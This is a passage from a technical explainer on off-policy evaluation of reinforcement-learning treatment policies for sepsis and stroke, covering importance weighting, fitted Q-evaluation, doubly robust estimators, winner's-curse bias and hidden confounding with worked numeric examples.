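The policy's value is the average of the total discounted reward $G(\tau)$ over the stays it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by $P_{\pi_b}(\tau)$ turns this into an average over the stays that doctors did produce:

$$V^\pi = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i$$

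The last expression is the ordinary importance sampling estimate from $n$ recorded patients. If doctors give a vasopressor to one in five patients in some state and the policy gives it to all of them, each patient who received it counts five times and the others don't count at all.

This estimate is right on average if the behaviour probabilities are correct and doctors sometimes chose every treatment that the policy might choose. In any one dataset it can still be absurd, because nothing limits the size of the weights. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, evaluated sepsis policies with a reward of ±100, and their unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

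$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The WIS estimate is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it always falls within their range. It has some bias in small samples, but this disappears as the number of patients grows.

Staying within the range doesn't make an estimate reliable. Take five invented patients, of whom only the first survives:

| Patient | Weight | Reward | Share of total weight |
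|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +100 | 96.2% |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 each | −100 each | 1.0% each |

The weighted rewards add up to 100 × 100 − 4 × 100 = 9,600. Ordinary importance sampling divides this by 5 and gets 1,920, which is impossible because no reward exceeds 100. WIS divides by 104 and gets about +92, which would mean 96% survival in a group where four out of five died. If the first patient had died and the others had lived, the estimate would have been about −92.

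The effective sample size measures how far a few patients dominate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{104^2}{100^2 + 4} \approx 1.08$$

With equal weights, the formula returns the actual number of patients. Here it returns 1.08, so the estimate is about as precise as one based on a single patient. The formula uses only the weights, so analysts can apply it before they look at any outcomes.

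### Eighteen agreements in a row

Most learned sepsis policies recommend one treatment per state. If doctors choose that treatment half the time, a patient's treatment matches the policy at all 18 four-hour steps with probability $(1/2)^{18}$, or 1 in 262,144. A patient who matched at every step would get a weight of 262,144, and anyone whose treatment differed even once would get zero. If all 17,083 admissions behind the AI Clinician had lasted 18 steps, the expected number of full matches would be 0.07. With 90% agreement at each step, 15% of patients would match fully.

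Gottesman and colleagues counted the matches in real data from MIMIC-III. They grouped patients into 750 states, learned a policy from 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 3,855, repeating this for 50 random splits. On average, only 25 test patients had a weight above zero. A policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, which is as close to the doctors as a single-treatment policy can get, matched only 167. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but by the formula above the true effective sample sizes are equal or lower, because unequal weights reduce them.

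The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 in the whole dataset, because doctors' decisions are less likely to differ from the policy over a short stay. The estimate for two days of sepsis treatment therefore came mostly from people who died or left within about 15 hours. Counting only patients whose treatment matched the policy also made never giving fluids or vasopressors look better than any other policy under one weighted estimator. Only patients who had received neither could match that policy, and doctors had withheld treatment from them because they were less ill.

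One variant, *per-decision* weighting, reduces the loss of data by multiplying the reward at step $t$ only by the ratios up to that step, so a later disagreement doesn't erase an earlier reward. This helps with intermediate rewards, but a reward based only on the outcome arrives at the last step, so it is still multiplied by all the ratios.

Researchers also *soften* the policy by dividing a small probability $\varepsilon$ among the treatments it doesn't recommend. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 25 options, the recommended treatment gets 0.99 and each of the others gets about 0.0004. A patient who received a different treatment on one occasion then has a weight above zero. But if doctors chose the two treatments equally often, the weight is still about 2,400 times smaller than if the patient had received the recommended one. Softening by this amount helps mainly when almost no patients received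 the recommended treatment every time, and the resulting estimate is for a slightly different policy.

### Probabilities that nobody recorded

The denominator of every weight is the probability that the doctor would choose the recorded treatment. Hospital records show what the doctor chose but not how likely the choice was, so analysts fit a model to predict it. Errors in this model multiply across steps, just as the ratios do. If the model gives 0.45 at each of 18 steps when the true probability is 0.50, the patient's weight is 6.7 times too large.

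The average weight gives a check on the behaviour model. Adding up $P_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,w(\tau)$ over all possible stays gives the sum of $P_\pi(\tau)$, which is 1, so correct weights should average about 1. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs against blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with only two decisions per patient. The largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$, which alone raises the average above 20 billion, and the effective sample size was 93.6. A long horizon can't explain this, so the behaviour model must have given almost no probability to treatments that some of these patients received.

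A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often doctors choose each treatment, so when it gives a treatment a probability of 10%, doctors choose it in about 10% of cases. A model can predict the most likely treatment well and still be poorly calibrated for rare ones. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) measured how errors in the behaviour probabilities affect the WIS estimate in a toy problem, where a program moved around a map for 15 steps. An average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could change the estimate by more than 50%.

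They then compared four kinds of behaviour model on sepsis patients, including a neural network and a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up what doctors did for the most similar patients. They measured each model's error as the share of probability that would have to move between treatments to match the "correct" distribution. For patients with SOFA scores of 0 to 4, the error was 0.21 for the neural network and 0.13 for nearest neighbours. For scores of 14 and above, where there are fewer patients to learn from, it was 0.43 and 0.20. This comparison somewhat favours nearest neighbours, because they also derived the "correct" distribution from each patient's nearest neighbours in the test set.

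A second experiment avoids that problem. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups and treated the doctors' behaviour in one, the evaluation group, as the policy to evaluate. They knew its true value because those patients had received that care. They then estimated the value from samples of 200 patients in the other group. With a random division, the mean squared error of a form of WIS was 2.48 using nearest neighbours and 4.04 using the neural network. When they put half of the patients who had never received a vasopressor into the evaluation group and everyone else into the other, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65.

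In 2024, Luo and colleagues were more sceptical, concluding that calibration can increase the variance of an estimate and that researchers should use it cautiously. They calibrated one behaviour model by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Afterwards, more of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The largest weights for a policy that chose treatments at random became even larger, and some crude policies still scored higher than the doctors.

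The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Raghu and colleagues replaced one type of model with another, which can correct the probabilities for a particular group of patients. Temperature scaling applies the same adjustment to everyone, so it can improve the average fit while making the probabilities of rare treatments less accurate. Larger weights also don't prove that an estimate has become less accurate. If doctors really choose a treatment 1% of the time, a ratio of 100 is correct, and a model that estimates 5% produces a steadier but biased estimate. Luo and colleagues had no true value to compare with, so they could not show that the larger weights made the estimates less accurate. Raghu and colleagues had one only for policies very similar to ordinary care.

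Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the probability of each treatment from the same data often gave a lower error than using the true probability. Suppose doctors give a drug half the time, but by chance 6 of 10 recorded patients received it. If we evaluate a policy that always gives the drug using the true probability of 0.5, each of the six patients has a weight of 2, for a total of 12. Using the observed frequency of 0.6 corrects for the extra treated patient, because each of the six then has a weight of about 1.67 and the total is 10, the number of patients in the data.

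The choice of behaviour model also affected which step length looked best in Sun and Tang's comparison. Researchers outside medicine have also tried calibrating the final weights instead of the behaviour probabilities. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one weight for each state-action pair, based on how often each policy would reach it, which avoids multiplying across steps. Calibrating these weights reduced the average error in a policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on robot-control data and from 0.18 to 0.11 on a pole-balancing task.

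### Predicting outcomes instead

The direct method does without weights. Analysts estimate the Q-function of the target policy and average it over the patients' first states:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_{i,1})\,\hat Q^\pi(s_{i,1}, a)$$

The estimate uses every patient, so it varies much less than the WIS estimate. It is correct only if $\hat Q^\pi$ is correct, including for treatments that similar patients rarely received. If $\hat Q^\pi$ is wrong, adding patients narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

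The direct method's estimate also depends on which Q-function it uses. Luo and colleagues write the method with the Q-function of the *behaviour* policy. Taken literally, their formula estimates the value of following the learned policy for one step and the doctors' usual care after that. Other researchers reuse the Q-function from training, which contains overestimates because the maximum in the Bellman equation selects values that are too high. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that estimates from the reused Q-function were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separately fitted one.

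One way to get a separate estimate is to simulate the policy in a model of how patients respond. Gottesman and colleagues did this for their sepsis policy and got a value of about 70. With their discount factor of 0.95 and stays of 13 steps, a value of about 50 would mean that no patients die. A value of 70 would also require the simulated patients to leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

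Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) learns the Q-function without simulating patients:

1. Fix the target policy $\pi$ and set $\hat Q_0$ to zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, with state $s$, treatment $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, calculate a target value: $y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat Q_k(s', a')$. At the end of a stay, the target is just $r$.
3. Fit a new function $\hat Q_{k+1}$ that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$.
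4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as many rounds as there are decisions in a long stay.
5. Average the final Q-values over the patients' first states, using the formula for the direct method.

Step 2 uses the policy's own choice instead of the maximum, so FQE isn't inherently biased toward overestimated treatments. Each round carries information back by one decision, so a death after 18 steps affects the value of the first decision only after 18 rounds. FQE still needs $\hat Q_k$ for the treatment that the policy would choose next. If few doctors chose that treatment, the value is an extrapolation, and the following rounds pass its error back to earlier decisions. Distortions in the records also affect the estimate, as they did with Frost and colleagues' binned data.

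### Combining weights and predictions

A doubly robust estimator starts from the predicted value and uses the weights only to correct the prediction errors. The calculation runs backwards from the last decision, with the value after it set to zero:

$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t = \hat V^\pi(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\left[r_t + \gamma \hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1} - \hat Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

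The errors in the square brackets average to zero if the Q-function is correct, whatever the weights are, and the correction removes the error in the Q-function if the weights are correct. The estimate is therefore consistent when either the Q-function or the weights are correct, though it can still be poor with a limited number of patients. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights, as WIS does.

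When both parts are wrong, large weights multiply the prediction errors, so a weighted doubly robust estimate, unlike a WIS estimate, can fall outside the possible range. Suppose the five invented patients each had one decision and the policy agreed with all five. The Q-function predicts 20 for the patient with the weight of 100, who survived, and 80 for each of the other four, who died. The average prediction is 68. The weighted correction is (100 × 80 − 4 × 180) / 104 = 70, so the estimate is 138, above the maximum of 100.

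In the sepsis experiments by Luo and colleagues, doubly robust estimates were sometimes far above the WIS estimates and sometimes far below, depending on the reward. They called both parts of the method "unrobust". With the outcome-only reward and with the SOFA and lactate reward, the largest errors in the Q-function occurred mostly among patients with high predicted values, which suggests that it had not learned to distinguish survivors from patients who died. The NEWS2 reward, which changes more smoothly, did not produce this pattern, so the reward affects both what a policy learns and how well researchers can evaluate it.

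Raghu and colleagues found that the choice of behaviour model made almost no difference to the doubly robust estimate. The two models gave mean squared errors of 2.04 and 2.02 in the random division, and both gave 3.90 in the second division. The estimate depended mainly on the Q-function, which was poor in the second division, and good weights did not make up for that.

### Which estimator ranks policies correctly?

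An estimator used to choose between policies only has to rank them correctly. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well estimators do this in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. The simulator has 1,440 possible patient states, which include four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes. A policy decides whether to give each of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, so there are eight treatment combinations. The reward is +1 if the patient recovers and −1 if the patient dies.

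Tang and Wiens generated 10,000 training patients and 10,000 validation patients, all treated at random. They trained 96 policies with networks of different sizes, learning rates and lengths of training, scored each policy on the validation patients, and repeated everything ten times with new patients. A rank correlation of 1 means that an estimator put all 96 policies in the correct order:

| Estimator | Rank correlation with true value | Typical error |
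|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Closest to the true values |
| WIS | 0.74 | Scores for good policies spread over almost the whole range from −1 to 1 |
| Simulation in a fitted model | 0.66 | Almost every policy scored close to 0 |
| Weighted doubly robust with FQE | 0.64 | Top-scoring policy sometimes more than 0.5 worse than the best |
| Q-values from training | Below 0.3 | Not a usable ranking |

The doubly robust estimator ranked policies worse than either of the methods it combines. Averaging the WIS and FQE scores worked better. All four proper OPE methods did well at the easier task of shortlisting, nearly always placing one of the best policies in their top five.

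This suggests a procedure that takes less computation than FQE alone. FQE needs a new series of models for each policy, or 1,920 fitted networks for 96 policies and 20 rounds, while WIS needs only one behaviour model for all 96. Tang and Wiens used WIS to select 24 policies and FQE to rank those, and the policy they chose was at least as good as the one chosen with FQE alone. With only 500 validation patients, however, WIS was too noisy to make the first selection reliably.

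The simulator made evaluation easier for every method than hospital data would. Random treatment covers all eight options in every state, which no hospital does, and the simulator's state contains everything that affects the outcome. When Tang and Wiens generated the validation data with a nearly optimal policy that rarely tried other treatments, the methods selected slightly worse policies. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the top policy is better than the doctors' treatment.

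On real patients, the estimators can disagree about the scale itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (2026) reports three estimates for one learned policy and for the clinicians:

| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| FQE | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

All three methods give the learned policy a higher value, but their estimates for the care patients actually received differ by about nine points. For that care, the target and behaviour policies are the same, so every weight is 1 and WIS is the average recorded reward. If all three methods used the same rewards and discount factor, FQE roughly doubled the value of the clinicians' policy, and an apparent gain of 0.66 is small compared with that error.

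Researchers can't settle such a disagreement by cross-validation, as they would when choosing between prediction models, because measuring an estimator's error requires the policy's true value. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) points out that finding this value is the original problem.

### The best of many scores

Most studies train many policies and report the one with the highest estimated value, which biases the reported value upward even when the estimator is unbiased. Suppose 500 policies are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest estimate will be about 15 points too high on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about learning algorithms that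 search for the policy with the highest estimated value, which will overestimate the value of the policy they find.

The size of the bias varies by dataset. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) measured it for one-off decisions about whom to treat, using a doubly robust estimator on the same data used to learn the policy. The estimate was 6.9% too high on one dataset and 23.6% too high on another, while two others showed no upward bias. Refitting only the estimator's prediction models on separate data made the estimates more optimistic, because the policy was still learned from the patients used to evaluate it.

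The usual remedy is to use separate groups of patients to learn the policies, choose between them and evaluate the chosen one. *A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems* (2020) compared this with reusing the data and with cross-validation, and only a separate evaluation dataset kept the estimate unbiased. In sepsis, though, the separate groups can be very small. If only 25 of 3,855 patients were treated as the policy recommends, dividing them between selection and evaluation leaves about a dozen for each.

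Komorowski and colleagues evaluated their chosen policy on a second database, so picking the best of 500 models can't explain the estimate of 84.5 there. Gao's return of 0.92 is a validation score, so model selection could have inflated it.

Evaluating a policy on new patients removes only the part of the bias that comes from chance. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that an error in the prediction model itself remains even when the policy is chosen and evaluated on different patients. Suppose doctors give less fluid to patients who look well, and nobody records how they look. A model fitted to any group of these patients will make low doses seem better than they are. The algorithm then chooses low doses because of this error, and a second model, fitted to different patients from the same hospital, overestimates their value in the same way.

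*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) argues that the best way to rank policies depends on the purpose. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid harm might prefer a policy with an estimate of 70 and an error of 5 to one with a higher estimate of 80 but an error of 40. Komorowski and colleagues follow a similar logic in using a lower confidence bound.

### Policies built to be evaluated

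Some researchers now design policies to be easier to evaluate. The most direct method is to keep the policy close to what doctors do. Gottesman and colleagues recommended policies that give several treatments a reasonable probability, partly because more patients' actual treatments then match the policy. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a language model in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. A free-text recommendation has no stated probability, so analysts can't calculate a weight for it. Pei and colleagues therefore restrict the model's output to the 25 usual combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and read off the exact probability of each.

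The model first learns to imitate doctors. At each step, the system draws eight suggestions from it, and a separately trained value network picks the best, with a preference for suggestions on which its two internal estimates agree. Let $F(a)$ be the probability that a single suggestion ranks no higher than treatment $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the probability that it ranks strictly lower. The system then chooses $a$ with probability

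$$\pi(a) = F(a)^8 - F^-(a)^8$$

This formula gives the exact numerator for every weight. It also shows how quickly the policy diverges from the doctors' choices. If the imitation model gives the top-ranked treatment a probability of 10%, the system chooses it with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. Where doctors also chose it 10% of the time, a single step multiplies the weight by 5.7.

On 500 MIMIC-III patients, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.881 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.667 for a model of the clinicians (difference 0.214, 95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). FQE also gave the policy a higher value, 0.685 compared with 0.567. But the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight at the end of the stay. The evaluation had also limited single-step ratios to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of them. Even a policy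 trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences from the behaviour model had multiplied over the stay.

Both estimates favour the new policy, but they imply very different death rates. In this group 15.2% of patients died, and the average stay had about ten decisions. If stays kept their length, a value of 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients die, whereas 0.685 would mean about 13%. Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the two methods as more informative than either alone, but acknowledge that both use the same fitted Q-functions. An error in those functions could therefore make the two methods agree.

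Disagreement between estimators is more useful as a warning. For a policy that chose treatments at random, FQE gave +0.395 and the doubly robust estimator gave −1.498, which is below the lowest possible value. For a policy in the style of the AI Clinician, they gave +0.646 and −0.517. Researchers who reported only FQE would have concluded that this policy was better than the clinicians. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimators for each policy: WIS, FQE, simulation in a fitted model and weighted doubly robust. These four aren't independent, because the weighted doubly robust estimator uses the values from FQE.

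At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues made reliable weights a condition of the evaluation. They blended each policy $q$ with the estimated behaviour policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_b(a \mid s) + \lambda\, q(a \mid s)$$

They then chose the largest $\lambda$ that passed several tests on validation patients, and reduced it further in any state where a ratio would otherwise have exceeded 20. At every time point, the effective sample size had to be at least 10% of the number of patients and no less than ten, and no patient could account for more than about 10% of the weight. None of these tests used the patients' outcomes, so the researchers could not adjust the blend to get a better result.

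For the 571 patients there, the estimated advantage over the clinicians fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The patients were sicker and the policy controlled only vasopressors, so the blending may not explain the smaller advantage. The weights were far more dependable than in the first evaluation, but they were calculated for a different policy. The smaller $\lambda$ has to be, the more the estimate describes the doctors' existing practice.

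## Does a higher estimated value show better treatment, or only differences between patients?

A policy can have a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions and still be worse, even when the estimate is based on data from many patients. The patients who received the treatments the policy recommended may have been less ill before treatment. Attributing the higher value to better treatment therefore requires assumptions about cause and effect.

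### What has to be true

Off-policy evaluation needs the same assumptions as any other attempt to infer a treatment's effect from past records, as Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, point out. There are three:

- *Consistency* means that a patient who received a treatment had the outcome they would have had if the policy had assigned it. The treatment therefore has to be well defined. The AI Clinician's open-ended top fluid level covers a mixture of doses, and a hospital that followed the policy might give a different mixture.
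- *Positivity* is the usual name for Wang and Tom's condition that every treatment had some chance of being used.
- *No unmeasured confounding* is the name for their other condition, that nothing outside the recorded history links the doctors' choice to the patient's prospects. When this holds at every decision, statisticians call it *sequential ignorability*.

Analysts can partly check positivity by counting, but they can't check the other two assumptions from the records. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, write that sequential ignorability almost always fails when nobody knows exactly how the decisions were made, because clinicians also use what they see at the bedside and what patients tell them. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) splits the patient's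 state into a recorded part $x$ and an unrecorded part $u$. Doctors choose action $a$ with probability $\pi_b(a \mid x, u)$, while the learned policy can use only $x$.

### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors usually treat sicker patients more intensively, which can make a helpful treatment look harmful. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*. In an invented example, 1,000 patients with septic shock have identical records. Half of them have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that their doctors notice but don't write down.

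| | Patients | Share who got a high vasopressor dose | Survival with high dose | Survival with low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 500 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal skin | 500 | 20% | 90% | 80% |

The high dose raises survival by 10 percentage points in patients with mottled skin and in those without. But 400 of the 500 patients who received the high dose had mottled skin, so only 66% of all high-dose patients survived, compared with 74% of low-dose patients.

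A policy that gives everyone the low dose would lower survival to 65%, from 70% under the doctors' actual care. But weighted importance sampling estimates 74% survival, so the policy appears to save four more patients in every hundred. In the records, half the patients received each dose, so every patient on the low dose gets a weight of 2, and the effective sample size is an adequate 500. FQE also gives 74%, because it averages the outcomes of the same patients.

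If the records had included the mottling, the weights would have been 5 for mottled patients on the low dose and 1.25 for the others, and both methods would have given the correct 65%. Because the records omit it, both estimates are nine points too high, so the agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct.

### How much hidden confounding would it take?

Namkoong and colleagues measure hidden confounding with a number called $\Gamma$. Take two patients with the same recorded history $h$ but different unrecorded features $u$ and $u'$. $\Gamma$ limits how much the odds of getting treatment $a$ instead of $a'$ can differ between them:

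$$\frac{\pi_b(a \mid h, u)\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h, u)}{\pi_b(a \mid h, u')\,/\,\pi_b(a' \mid h, u')} \le \Gamma$$

There is no hidden confounding when $\Gamma = 1$. In the example above, the odds of a high dose are 4 to 1 with mottled skin and 1 to 4 without it, so $\Gamma$ is 16.

Much smaller values of $\Gamma$ can badly bias an estimate when the confounding recurs at every decision. In a toy example from Namkoong and colleagues, half the patients will do well and half badly regardless of treatment, but doctors are somewhat more likely to treat those who will do well. With $\Gamma = 2$, they treat 59% of the first group and 41% of the second at each decision. The true success rate of always treating is 50%, but even with unlimited data, the estimated rate is 59% for one decision, 85% for five and 99.8% for eighteen. A modest bias repeated over 18 decisions could therefore produce an estimate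 of near-universal survival like the AI Clinician's, although nobody has shown that this happened.

Because of this growth, Namkoong and colleagues developed a method for cases where hidden confounding affects only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. For a chosen $\Gamma$, it calculates the lowest and highest values that a policy could have. The uncertain part is how patients who did *not* get the treatment would have fared with it. To find the worst case, the method fits a prediction that counts each overestimate $\Gamma$ times as heavily as an underestimate. If a share $p$ of the treated patients survived, this gives

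$$p_{\text{worst}} = \frac{p}{p + \Gamma(1-p)}$$

for the untreated ones. In the mottled-skin example, 74% survived on the low dose. With $\Gamma = 2$, the worst case for the other 500 patients is 59%, so the low-dose policy could have a survival rate as low as 66%. The same calculation in the other direction gives the high-dose policy a best case of 73%. The two ranges start to overlap at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5, so fairly weak hidden confounding could explain the low dose's apparent advantage. The value of $\Gamma$ at which a conclusion stops being safe is called its *design sensitivity*.

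They tested the method in a sepsis simulator like the one Tang and Wiens used. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first of up to five decisions. Simulated doctors gave antibiotics more often to patients who were going to do well, so standard evaluation exaggerated the benefit. When the true $\Gamma$ was 5, the new bounds still showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides every patient's weight by $\Gamma$, supported that conclusion only up to 1.75.

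Analysts can't estimate $\Gamma$ from the records, so they have to ask clinicians how strongly unrecorded observations affect their choices. The restriction to one confounded decision also suits fluids and vasopressors poorly, because doctors adjust them repeatedly by looking at the patient. Namkoong and colleagues say that even a handful of confounded decisions would require a different mathematical approach, and they found too few matching patients for reliable estimates beyond ten steps. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for an unlimited number of decisions and demonstrates them on a small grid world.

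### A gain that disappeared

Even when the records include severity, it can distort an estimate if the analysis adjusts for it badly. This may have happened in the Korean stroke study by Rhee, which used a registry of 20 large hospitals.

The first of the two decisions comes in the acute phase and the second at discharge. At each, the policy chooses among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin. The most common option, two antiplatelet drugs, made up 58.9% of discharge prescriptions. The main outcome is the modified Rankin Scale (mRS) three months later, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The final reward is

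$$r = -\frac{\text{mRS}}{6} - 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{death}] + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{mRS} \le 1]$$

Rhee trained a policy with conservative Q-learning and used FQE to estimate how much better it was than the doctors. The estimated gain was first +0.0069 (p = 0.048), then +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) after Rhee added a penalty of 0.2 for patients whose stroke symptoms got clearly worse within 72 hours. The second gain is tiny, equivalent to about 0.06 points on the seven-point scale, but it is highly statistically significant by the usual standard.

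A patient who arrives with a severe stroke will probably have a poor outcome under any of the six options. Rhee therefore trained a separate model to predict each patient's mRS from 743 baseline features, excluding treatment, and used only the difference between the actual and predicted outcome as the reward:

$$r' = -\frac{\text{mRS} - \hat f(x_0)}{6}$$

Here $\hat f(x_0)$ is the predicted mRS, which explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. Applying the same adjustment to the penalty for early worsening reduced the gain to +0.0025 (p = 0.291), which can't be distinguished from zero.

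To find out which adjustment mattered, Rhee crossed the two in a 2 × 2 factorial experiment:

| Final reward | Original penalty for worsening | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.0101 | About +0.006, implied by the reported average effect |
| Adjusted | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Adjusting the final reward but keeping the original penalty lowered the estimate by 0.0167, which made the policy look worse than the doctors. That drop is more than twice the overall fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. Adjusting the penalty as well brought the estimate back above zero.

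The same pattern appeared in one-year outcomes. Among the 35,744 patients followed for one year, the gain was +0.0133 (p = 0.001) with the original reward and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) with the adjusted one. This shows that the problem isn't specific to three-month outcomes, but it isn't an independent replication, because these patients come from the same registry and largely overlap with the main cohort.

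### What the adjustment can and can't prove

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the reward contains the patient's prognosis as well as the effect of treatment. But prognosis in the reward should not bias a correct comparison. The prediction $\hat f(x_0)$ depends only on the patient's condition before treatment, so subtracting it changes the value of every policy by the same amount:

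$$V'_\pi = V_\pi + \frac{\gamma}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_0)]$$

The extra term cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's. *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* (2015) relies on the same fact. Subtracting any function of the patient's characteristics from the outcome leaves the best treatment rule unchanged and can make that rule easier to find by removing differences unrelated to treatment.

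The fall therefore needs another explanation. FQE may have adjusted poorly for severity when the reward included it, in which case the lower figure is probably the better one. Each reward also produced a new policy, so the estimates don't all describe the same treatment. And the adjusted reward drops the extra terms for death and for a very good outcome, which changes the goal. The experiment doesn't separate these causes or establish why the gain of +0.0101 appeared, but it gives good reason to distrust that gain, which became −0.0065 after a change that should have made little difference.

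The adjustment might also remove some real benefit. If doctors choose treatments largely by baseline condition, a model that predicts outcomes from that condition also captures part of the treatments' effect. When Rhee added artificial effects of known size to simulated outcomes, the adjusted data recovered only 74–77% of them. A loss of that size would explain only part of the fall, and the gain is still very small after correcting for it.

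Two analyses that didn't use reinforcement learning also found little benefit. One compared predicted outcomes with and without a statin. The estimated benefit fell by 75% after the adjustment, and by 90% among the 9,900 patients who had a realistic chance of either treatment. The other found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes with any of the treatments compared.

The study provides less evidence about long sequences of decisions, because 98.3% of its 421 state features don't change between the two steps. Six of the seven that do change record the treatment itself, and the seventh, a stroke severity score at 24 hours, is missing for about 80% of patients. There was also little room for improvement, since more than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation were already on an anticoagulant. Rhee is the only author, works for a medical AI company and used a single registry,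 so another group needs to confirm the result.

### Why a high E-value gave no protection

Researchers often report an *E-value* to show how robust a result is to confounding. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced it as the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio RR above 1:

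$$E = \text{RR} + \sqrt{\text{RR}\,(\text{RR} - 1)}$$

If a treatment appears to double the chance of recovery, the E-value is 3.4. A hidden factor would have to make both treatment and recovery at least 3.4 times as likely to account for the whole effect.

Rhee explains that an E-value covers only *unmeasured* confounders. The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which seems high enough to rule out any plausible confounder of that kind. But the severity of these strokes was in the records, and an E-value does not show whether an analysis adjusted properly for something it measured.

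The E-value was also misleading. A policy's value isn't a risk ratio, so Rhee converted the gain in value into one by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. This turned a difference of 0.06 points in disability into a risk ratio of about 9.4. The conversion measures how precise the estimate is rather than how large the effect is. Treating all 15 of the study's cross-validation results as independent, instead of only its three random repeats, would raise the E-value to 302 for the same gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably overstates the risk ratio.

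The usual formula for converting an effect on a continuous outcome to a risk ratio is $\text{RR} \approx e^{0.91d}$, where $d$ is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. *Stable Marital Histories Predict Happiness and Health Across Educational Groups* takes this formula from VanderWeele and Ding. The standard deviation of mRS in this cohort was 1.7. If the whole gain is a difference in mRS, $d$ is 0.036, the risk ratio is 1.03 and the E-value is about 1.2. By that calculation, a weak confounder could have explained the gain from the start.

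### Are the weighted patients comparable?

*Covariate balance* is a more direct check. If the model of the doctors' behaviour is correct, weighting should give the treatment groups similar characteristics before treatment. Suppose the doctors in the earlier example had recorded mottled skin. It would appear in 80% of the high-dose group and 20% of the low-dose group, and correct weights would bring both figures to 50%.

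Spear and colleagues applied this check to the standard sepsis task. For each feature, such as blood pressure, they compared patients who had received one sequence of treatments with patients who had received another:

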